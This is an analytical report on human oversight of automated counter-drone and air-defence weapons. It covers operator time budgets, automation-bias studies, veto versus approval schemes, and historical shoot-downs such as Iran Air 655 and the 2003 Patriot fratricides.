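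| Target | Attempts | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Video showed the interceptor passing through the target |
| Virtual, moving at 8 m/s | 8 | 4 | Interceptor came within 3 m |
| Real aircraft, evading | 6 | 3 | Pilots had to turn away to avoid a collision |

The interceptor came as close as 0.3 metres to the moving virtual target. In two of the four failures it missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, and in the other two it steered away from the target, probably because its estimate of the target's position was badly wrong.

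The distances in the flights against the real aircraft are less certain. The target's log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated the distances from the size of the target in video stills. Their estimates for the three successes were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, all outside the three-metre standard for virtual targets. However, the interceptor probably came closer than 6.0 and 8.1 metres in the latter two, and the pilots were deliberately preventing a hit.

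Six attempts are too few to give a useful success rate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. The flights also don't establish that the policy did worse than in simulation, since a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has about a one in ten chance of failing at least three of six attempts. The target was also slow, flying at about 15 metres a second, less than a third of the speed of a Shahed at 110 miles per hour (about 49 metres a second). The interceptor's top speed was about 40 metres a second, so it could not catch such a Shahed from behind.

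Even so, the flights are better evidence than another simulation would have been, because they exposed problems that the simulator had left out. In the first attempt against the real aircraft, the camera software locked onto a bird or another aircraft. The operators mistook it for the target and switched the policy on. Six seconds later, the software had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds, but the interceptor was still flying towards its estimate of where the object should be. Van Hamersveld and colleagues see this persistence as a strength, since it can carry an interceptor through gaps in detection. But it helps only if the object is the right target, and the simulator had no false detections from which the policy might have learned when not to persist. The operators did check the target, but they relied on the same camera feed as the software.

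In early flights, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained at 40 to 50, and the team found that the rates had to match. Each training attempt ended at interception, but in flight the policy kept going after it had flown through a virtual target and turned hard to find it again. It also constantly swung the rudder from side to side, and the team tested several explanations without finding the cause.

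After the flights, the team discovered a mistake in the simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had intercepted targets anyway. Van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but the successful flights also did not reveal a serious error in the simulator. Someone who used that simulator to predict hit rates against other targets would have got wrong answers.

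### What a defender does when its link fails

A pilot on the ground could switch the policy off at any time during these flights, and every success against the real aircraft ended with the pilots taking over. The pilots could intervene because the link worked and they could see both aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report no flight in which the link failed.

A broken link is a harder problem under supervision with veto than under per-target approval, because the absence of a stop command can mean either that the operator has no objection or that the link has failed. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by having the operator's station send a signal every second or so. If the signal stops, the veto no longer works, and the weapon must respond in a way its designers have chosen in advance.

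An automated defence that loses its link to the human operator could hold fire. This protects friendly and civil aircraft, but it also lets an attacker switch off the defence by jamming one link. Link failures would then tend to come at the worst time, because the attacker chooses when to jam.

An interceptor drone that loses communication could return to base, which saves the interceptor but removes it from the defence. It must also find its way back, possibly without satellite navigation, while carrying an explosive charge towards its own side. Other defenders may detect an incoming drone that does not respond by radio and attack it. Guns and lasers do not have the option of returning.

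A defender that loses its link could also continue within limits that a commander set in advance. Silveria and colleagues' defenders work this way. They attack any drone that comes within a metre of the vehicle, and nobody can call them off by radio. Jamming the link doesn't stop such a defence, but the limits may be out of date. A friendly aircraft may have changed its route since the commander set them, and the defender cannot learn this. In one real incident, a battery that had lost contact with its command shot down a harmless aircraft.

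Whether it is better to hold fire or continue depends on what else is likely to be in the air. Suppose a single unidentified drone threatens a loss of 4 if it is hostile, the interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting, and hitting a friendly aircraft causes a loss of 20. If $f$ is the chance that the drone is friendly, holding fire gives an expected loss of $4(1-f)$, and engaging gives $1.2(1-f) + 14f$. Engaging is better only if $f$ is below one in six. If hitting a friendly aircraft causes a loss of 100, the limit is about one in 26. The right default can therefore differ between sectors, and so can the form of oversight.

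The default response to a lost link can also change during an engagement. A launcher that loses its link before firing can wait. But if an interceptor loses its link two seconds from a target that an operator has already approved, continuing may be safer if turning away would send it over a town.

Distributed allocation makes a veto harder to enforce, because a stop command has to reach every defender that might take the target. Suppose an operator recognises drone A as friendly and tells interceptor 1 to leave it alone. If interceptor 2 does not receive the veto, but only the information that A is unassigned, it may pursue A. A method like CC-OPI could make this worse, because it removes the distance penalty for urgent unassigned tasks. The defenders would need to record vetoes separately and pass them on, much as Liu and Zhang's drones pass on their lists of completed tasks. However, with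 about 15 encounters in a mission of about 20 minutes, a veto could easily arrive after the interceptor had hit the friendly drone.

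## How much a human operator can judge in the time available

Even when every link works, an operator can judge only so many drones before they arrive. The time available for human judgement is

$$T = \frac{R_{\text{detect}} - R_{\text{min}}}{v} - t_{\text{system}}$$

Here $R_{\text{detect}}$ is the range at which the sensors first detect the drones, $R_{\text{min}}$ is the shortest range at which an effector can still engage them, and $v$ is their speed. The system takes $t_{\text{system}}$ to track and classify the drones and recommend effectors. The number of drones that one operator can judge is the available time $T$ divided by the time per judgement, rounded down.

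Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors detect a swarm at 5 kilometres, the drones fly at 50 metres a second and the effectors have a minimum range of 500 metres. The drones reach that range in 90 seconds. The system needs 20 of those seconds, which leaves the operator 70. At 10 seconds per judgement, one operator can judge seven drones, so judging 50 drones takes eight operators.

| Change to the example | Time for judgement | Drones per operator | Operators for 50 drones |
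|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 s | 7 | 8 |
| Each judgement takes 20 s | 70 s | 3 | 17 |
| Drones fly at 100 m/s | 25 s | 2 | 25 |
| Detection at 2.5 km | 20 s | 2 | 25 |
| Detection at 15 km | 270 s | 27 | 2 |

An operator can make fewer judgements if the detection range is halved than if each judgement takes twice as long, because the system still needs the same 20 seconds and the effectors still need the same 500 metres. For the same reason, placing a sensor further out can help more than training operators to decide faster.

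The calculation assumes that all 50 drones arrive together. If they arrive evenly over five minutes, two operators are enough. The calculation also assumes that every judgement takes exactly 10 seconds. If 10 seconds is only the average, an operator with seven drones will run out of time about half the time. With a standard deviation of five seconds, an operator could take on only five drones and have a 96 per cent chance of finishing, so the defence would need ten operators. They would also have to divide the drones among themselves without leaving any out. The 70 seconds must also include the interceptor's flight time.

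The 10 seconds is the most uncertain figure. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) say in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* that operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. They propose measuring in trials how long operators take to acknowledge an alert and verify a target. Those measurements would replace the 10-second guess in the formula.

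### A choice every tenth of a second

Palmas's simulated attack leaves much less time. His arena is 200 metres across, and the drones start at one edge, about 130 to 160 metres from the centres of the protected zones. Flying straight at their top speeds of 10 to 30 metres a second, they would cover that distance in roughly 4 to 16 seconds. Only the slowest drones, on average 20 of the 50, leave an operator enough time for even one ten-second judgement.

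The four effectors each choose a target every 0.1 seconds, which makes 40 choices a second. If a person took 10 seconds to approve each choice, the defence would need 400 people working at once, and every approval would come 10 seconds late. Many choices only repeat the last one, so an operator could approve shots instead, but the guns together can fire up to eight a second. The least demanding option would be to approve each drone once as a legitimate target, which would still require 50 judgements in about 16 seconds.

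An operator in this scenario therefore cannot do as Palmas proposes and approve or change the policy's recommendations one by one. The operator could instead approve the defence against the whole attack, or set limits before the attack began.

A real site with longer-range sensors would give people more time. But Palmas trained the policy to revise its choices ten times a second, and the damage figures come from a policy that could do so. If the guns waited 10 seconds for an operator's answer, the drones would have moved 100 to 300 metres, and the policy's original choice might no longer make sense.

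### Identifying aircraft with help from software

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested trained counter-drone operators. The closest recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 officer cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

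Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were hidden. They first gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was correct or wrong at random.

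The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These higher figures matter more for oversight, because an operator is there to catch the software's mistakes.

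Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and members of the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

It is doubtful whether the figures support that conclusion. The study counts people as following advice only if they switch their answer. It describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 rounds for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count may include rounds in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

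The comparison between the groups is more reliable, although it does not show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice, against 52 per cent for the other group. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both differences. Military training may explain it, but the groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

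Even the 8.3 per cent is probably too low for counter-drone operators. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator usually has no earlier answer and sees a track that the software has already labelled hostile. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate. An accurate classifier could therefore make its operators worse at catching its rare mistakes.

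Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three studies that found some bias also used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of it was much weaker than in the others. Another five that found bias used workers on an online task platform, who had no stake in the answers and good reason to hurry. The review's groups of studies that found bias add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.

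An operator with 10 seconds per drone is an expert with a lot at stake, but has to hurry. Trained crews can show automation bias too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that US Army investigators found it contributed when Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Watching many drones at once

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. In two online studies, with 16 and 18 members of the public, participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to say which of four colours it had been. They then rated their workload from 1 to 7.

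Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, participants were less accurate than when it stayed the same, and when it fell by eight or more, accuracy improved. Hunt and colleagues graph these differences without giving effect sizes, and the samples were small. Participants described the large increases as stressful, and one reported feeling "panicked".

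The number of drones facing an airbase defender may rise from zero to 50 within seconds. If a sudden increase makes people slower or less accurate, the first few judgements will take longer than average, leaving less time for every later drone. Hunt and colleagues suggest starting operators with small increases. A counter-drone display could reveal the tracks gradually, but the drones not yet shown would keep approaching.

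Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set a universal limit on how many drones one person can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. Their participants had to notice a missing drone, a task that software could often do for them. Deciding whether a drone is hostile takes different skills.

The operator's workload can also be uneven. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model. They were under less strain when the swarm completed subtasks by itself, and under more strain when a subtask failed and they had to consult the model again. If this also holds for air defence, the operator will have the most to do when the automation is working badly. A defence with enough staff for the average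 number of problems could still have too few when a single error mislabels a whole formation.

Long quiet periods also make it harder for operators to judge a threat. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) that people who supervise largely autonomous systems get bored and stop paying attention, though they refer to research on this without naming a study. They contrast today's automated systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while a drone-defence operator may have 10 seconds to judge the first drone after watching an empty screen for a week.

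### Displays, explanations and extra help

Better displays could help operators make each judgement faster. Doroftei and colleagues recommend, based on counter-drone trials, that displays show the uncertainty around each position and fade symbols as their data age. They also recommend pointing a camera at a track as soon as the operator selects it, and showing the latest image, the recent track and any radio identification together. The software should group alerts by track and limit repeats so that operators don't receive too many.

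If such a display cut the time per judgement from 10 seconds to seven, an operator in the first example could judge ten drones instead of seven, and 50 drones would need five operators instead of eight. Doroftei and colleagues say that the camera link and the combined evidence had a "clear, measurable impact" in trials. But they report only general patterns, to protect participants' confidentiality, so their recommendations are better treated as expert observation than as measured effects. Some of their suggestions also take time. Watching a 30-second replay at normal speed, for example, would take the time an operator needs to judge three other drones.

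An extra tool can even make the defence worse. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, an experiment from 2016 or earlier, participants classified aircraft and defended a ship in a simulation. One group also had a tool called CHEX to help them notice changes. Hostile aircraft hit the ship more often in that group, by about 0.77 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. Its statistics indicate 51 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is worth taking seriously. The tool did not significantly change how accurately participants classified aircraft. Participants with the tool reported a higher workload, probably because they had one more thing to monitor. A tool that appeared only when the operator had missed something might do less harm.

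Evidence on whether AI explanations help people make decisions is mixed and comes mostly from other fields. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from AI. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but more advanced explanations helped especially in those cases. The findings on cybersecurity decisions in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on how effective current explanation methods are. If reading an explanation added five seconds per drone, the operator in the first example could judge only four drones instead of seven, so the explanations would have to improve those four judgements a lot to make up for the other three.

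Confidence displays can mislead people too. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Both advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so the label gave cadets no useful information about which advice to follow. Cadets still changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases with the adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent with the other. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the label were accurate.

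Small details of presentation can have similar effects. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts made security analysts more likely to rely too much on the software or to remain sceptical of it.

Adaptive automation gives operators more help when they are busy. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* reports an experiment, from 2016 or earlier, that tried this in simulated air traffic control and measured workload from brain activity. When workload was high, the interface was designed to show only critical alarms. In a counter-drone system, the software would have to decide which alarms were critical, partly from the same classifications the operator is supposed to check. If the software confidently labelled a friendly drone hostile, it might not raise an alarm.

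No study found so far combines a swarm simulation, degraded information and real operators. Pandey and Muniraj simulate missed detections but include no people. Participants in Hunt and colleagues' study watched a swarm with nothing hidden, while the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study judged partly hidden aircraft one at a time and had no weapons to allocate. The combination matters because poor information slows each judgement and a larger swarm leaves less time for it. Testing information quality and swarm size separately could miss the point at which an operator starts approving without checking.

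### Fifty drones, one of them friendly

An operator's task depends on the form of oversight. Suppose the software in the first example labels all 50 drones hostile, but one is friendly. The operator has 70 seconds, needs 10 to examine each drone, and always recognises the friendly one on examining it. There are enough effectors for every drone.

| Oversight | Hostile drones engaged, out of 49 | Chance of engaging the friendly drone |
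|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval, one operator | About 7 | 0% |
| Per-target approval, eight operators | 49 | 0% |
| Approval in five groups of ten | About 48 | 90% |
| Veto, drones examined in random order | 49 | 86% |
| Veto, least certain labels examined first | 49 | 0% if the friendly drone is among the first seven, otherwise 100% |
| Advance authorisation covering all 50 | 49 | 100% |

Operators who must approve each target have to decide quickly. One operator protects the friendly drone completely but leaves about 42 hostile drones unengaged, which few commanders would accept. Eight operators solve the problem in theory, but the base would need eight trained people on duty whenever a swarm might arrive.

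Approving groups saves time because the operator examines only part of each group. With 14 seconds per group, the operator in the example can look closely at one drone in ten and must assume the others are similar. This works well if the drones in a group belong together. If each label has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a group of ten has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, and a group of 50 has a 64 per cent chance. Grouping drones by where they came from would probably be safer than grouping them by which effector is available.

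An operator with a veto has to find the one wrong engagement but does not have to approve the 49 correct ones. Checking seven drones at random gives only a 14 per cent chance of finding it. A display that lists the least certain labels first could make the search much easier, but it would not help if the software labels the friendly drone as hostile with high confidence, as it might if both sides fly the same model.

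The veto figures also depend on the system waiting the full 70 seconds before firing. If it fires as soon as it has allocated the effectors, the operator may have time to examine one drone or none. Firing early is often better for other reasons, including where the wreckage falls, so giving the operator time for a useful veto may mean losing some of those advantages.

With advance authorisation, the commander must predict which aircraft will be in the area and how the system will treat them, and the operator doesn't have to do anything during the 70 seconds. If the limits exclude the friendly drone's route and the drone stays on it, the chance of engaging it falls to zero, but the system also won't engage any hostile drone on the same route.

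### When a person makes the outcome worse

Automation could allow a defence to engage more drones. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat argue that operators who analyse each track and activate each weapon by hand are too slow against a swarm. They propose that a person should confirm which tracks are hostile and the system should then choose the effectors and engage. They expect this to be faster and to remove human error from the choice of interception, but they give no data from operators.

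Their proposal leaves identification to the operator, which protects friendly aircraft but is probably the slower task. If identification takes seven of the 10 seconds and choosing an effector takes three, automating the choice raises the number of drones per operator from seven to 10. This is a useful gain, but 50 drones would still need five operators.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the military ethicist Jovana Davidovic argues that some systems, such as ship defences that must react faster than people can, work less well with a person in the loop. In such cases, she writes, safety cannot justify keeping the person there.

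An operator can do harm even when there is plenty of time. Suppose the software labels 100 drones hostile, but two of them are friendly. An operator examines them all, correctly refuses to engage 80 per cent of the friendly drones, and wrongly refuses to engage 10 per cent of the hostile ones. As in an earlier example, a hostile drone that gets through causes a loss of 4, hitting a friendly one causes a loss of 20, and each shot has a 0.7 chance of hitting.

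The operator prevents an average of 1.6 engagements of friendly drones, which reduces losses by 1.6 × 0.7 × 20 = 22.4. But 9.8 hostile drones go unengaged, which adds losses of 9.8 × 0.7 × 4 = 27.4. The defence would have done slightly better without the operator. If hitting a friendly aircraft caused a loss of 100 instead of 20, the operator would prevent losses of 112, far more than the 27.4 added. Davidovic's argument is therefore right in some cases, depending on operators' error rates and how much weight the defender gives to friendly and civilian losses. We found no experiment that measured those error rates for counter-drone operators.

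Davidovic also argues that testing can remove human judgement even when operators have enough time. She imagines testers who distrust a correct target label whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting information, and the testers start to agree with the software. The system scores better partly because its developers have tuned the display to make people accept its recommendations. If a real school bus appeared later, the operator might not see it. Tests with deliberately wrong recommendations could reveal whether operators can still catch errors.

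In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl discuss the risk of "nominal human control", in which someone is present mainly to satisfy a rule and may be blamed for what the machine does. Their six dimensions of control include knowledge, time, power, freedom to choose among the available actions, and the ability to predict what the system will do.

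One operator who has 70 seconds to judge 50 drones is short of time, however well the system does on the other five criteria. A faster "approve" button would not help, because the operator spends the time judging.

### Judging before the attack

If people cannot judge fast enough during an attack, they can do some of the judging beforehand. Boardman and McNeish accept that control in advance may be the only feasible option for point defence, or when there are too many systems for people to supervise. They add that this makes earlier decisions more important, such as when and where to use the system, what it may do and when it must stop.

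In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that careful moral reasoning cannot be sped up, so people should do it when they have time. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would work with a system in training, exercises and simulation before authorising it. They could slow down a simulated engagement to examine each decision, then run a swarm at full speed many times to see how the results vary.

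This answers the argument from speed only if the rehearsal includes the difficult cases. Palmas's simulation has no friendly drones, so a commander who rehearsed in it would learn a lot about which zones the guns protect but nothing about how the guns respond to friendly drones. Devitt does not set specific limits for any weapon.

Davidovic would probably accept much of this. She considers it reasonable to want human judgement at some point in a system's life. Her example is the Aegis ship-defence system, where the commander chooses settings for different threats beforehand. She also sees no important moral difference between choosing one target and defining a set of targets in advance, provided the information is equally good.

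The need for speed is a reason to make the judgement earlier, but a person still needs to make it. An earlier judgement rests on poorer information. Shortly before a shot, an operator may have a camera image of the drone and the latest flight plans. A commander who authorised the engagement six hours earlier had only a description, such as "a small aircraft without a transponder flying towards the base", which may also fit a friendly drone coming home. An earlier authorisation should therefore cover a smaller area, a shorter period and fewer types of target.

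The length of an authorisation matters because circumstances can change while it is in force. If a friendly aircraft enters an area unexpectedly once every 100 hours on average, a 12-hour authorisation has about an 11 per cent chance of covering such a visit, and a 30-minute one has about a 0.5 per cent chance. Issuing 24 half-hour authorisations in a row without checking anything carries the same 11 per cent risk, so the benefit comes from someone checking the current flight plans each time.

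A defender can also combine narrow limits with per-target approval. If 43 of the 50 drones come in over a stretch of sea closed to friendly aircraft, the system can engage them under advance authorisation. One operator then has time to judge the seven that approach along an air corridor. An attacker who learned of this arrangement could send 20 along the corridor instead, and the defender would need three operators there. Leins and Kaspersen would first ask whether automation is the right choice. Part of the answer here may be to place a sensor further out, since one operator could judge all 20 if they were detected at 15 kilometres.

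## What happened with automated air defence in service

Since about 1980, when the US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves. This is the longest record of people overseeing automated engagement, and it includes real attacks, inexperienced crews and airliners, none of which appear in the swarm simulations.

### Twenty-eight systems

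Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles, 11 defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts chose them to cover the main types, the leading developers and the years since the 1970s. They deliberately included three families of systems that had shot down airliners, as well as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners against autonomous weapons had described as acceptable.

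For each system, they recorded which functions the software performs and how upgrades had changed this. Where they could, they also recorded the system's response time in automatic mode and the number of targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The operator in the earlier example, who takes 10 seconds per judgement, could not judge one target in that time. However, six seconds is how fast the system can respond, and a crew often has longer, for example when a ship detects an aircraft that is still several minutes away.

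Much of the information in the catalogue comes from manufacturers, defence ministries and the trade press, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not verify the systems' exact capabilities. Rules of engagement may also mean that a system that can fire by itself rarely does so, but these rules change and are hard to establish from outside. The catalogue therefore shows what crews could delegate, but not how often they did. Bode and Watts take their evidence of how the systems were used in practice from failures in which air defences shot down three airliners and two friendly jets.

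One of the airliners was Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Dutch investigators identified the weapon, but Bode and Watts could not establish how much control the launcher's crew had. The launcher seems to have operated without the command vehicle and large radar that normally accompany it, so the crew would have had little way to recognise an airliner. More is known about the other four aircraft.

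### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

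The airliner was climbing. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, and three others came to believe the same. The investigators could not explain this. Bode and Watts describe a possible cause that later analysts found. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft losing height. (Bode and Watts write at one point that the display showed the airliner descending, but this contradicts the official findings and their own account of the case.)

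A setting on another console may explain why the crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airfield where the airliner had taken off. The equipment's range setting did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to keep adjusting it by hand. The equipment picked up a military code, possibly from a different aircraft, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

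The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide, while his ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and he wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles. The false report that it was descending came when it was 12 to 15 miles away, which left between 20 seconds and a minute to check it. The crew also sent repeated warnings on military and international emergency frequencies. They took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

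The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data over a link but did not have Aegis. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and he did not fire. His specialists recognised the aircraft's commercial code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. Another crew could therefore interpret the same data correctly, though the Sides was not in the gun battle.

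Crowe argued that the crew's mistakes probably did not change the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label did more harm than the display, because it meant the crew had to prove within minutes that the aircraft was harmless. But Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he had first wrongly told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

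Crowe defended the captain but recommended that the large shared display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Defense Secretary announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody in the Navy faced disciplinary action.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve each target, and an automatic mode, in which the crew can only veto. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory and has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

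Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a person could not manage each step of an engagement in time. The apparent success made the Army complacent. Over the following years, it relied more on the automatic mode, trained its crews less, and staffed them with less experienced people.

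During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew would therefore have thought their own battery was under attack. They sent an electronic identification query and got no response. According to the British findings that Bode and Watts quote, the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

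The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models used worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were loose enough to fit a friendly jet. The British investigators also listed as factors the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery operating on its own. A person decided to fire, relying on a wrong label and an unanswered query. More time would have helped only if the crew had used it to consult another source.

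After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check before anything fired. About a week later, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the false track. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker detected the F-18 instead.

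The communication link delivered the order in this case, but the order had an effect the officer did not intend, because he either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they were engaging. A drone defence that required approval in one sector and used advance authorisation in the next would create more opportunities for this mistake, so operators would need to see the current mode of every weapon.

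In two of its 11 engagements during the invasion, or 18 per cent, Patriot shot down a friendly jet. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also excludes friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but did not fire at. Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery.

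### What the Patriot crews had learned

The shoot-downs did not surprise Hawley. He had warned the Army about automated command and control in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. After the war, the general in charge of air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

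Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. The crews' training emphasised routine drills, so they could carry out the procedures but had little practice in recognising when the system was wrong. An Army board that investigated the shoot-downs also criticised these drills. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever supervision the rules require. Laboratory studies of automation bias are consistent with this argument, but the Patriot crews had also been told explicitly to trust the software.

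This account comes from someone whose advice the Army had ignored, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The Army later changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's labels. But according to Hawley, training was still too short in 2017, and crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

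After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, took the more drastic step of letting batteries fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. In effect, it replaced a veto with a requirement that a distant headquarters approve each target. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fighting. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so no one died because of the restriction.

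### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range air-defence vehicle, at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iranian officials are the main source for what the crew knew, and they are not very reliable. They first denied that a missile could have hit the aircraft, then blamed human error. According to the Revolutionary Guards commander whom Bode and Watts quote, the air-defence network had warned its crews several times that cruise missiles were on the way, and this crew took the airliner for one of them. They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. They tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic,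 and they fired anyway. The country's civil aviation authority later reported that, under Iran's air-defence procedures, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre and had received no order to fire had to hold fire.

The authority also reported that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning its radar properly. It said the headings on the screen were wrong by about 107 degrees, so an airliner flying away from Tehran seemed to be approaching the city. If so, the operator would have needed another source of information as well as more time. A Tor-M1 typically works without a connection to the wider radar network, and this crew seems to have had no clear picture of civil air traffic.

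It is unclear whether the vehicle was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified it. In that case, a person misidentified the aircraft. It was in a civil corridor, at an airliner's speed and height, but the vehicle's crew were expecting cruise missiles.

### Has air defence set a weak norm?

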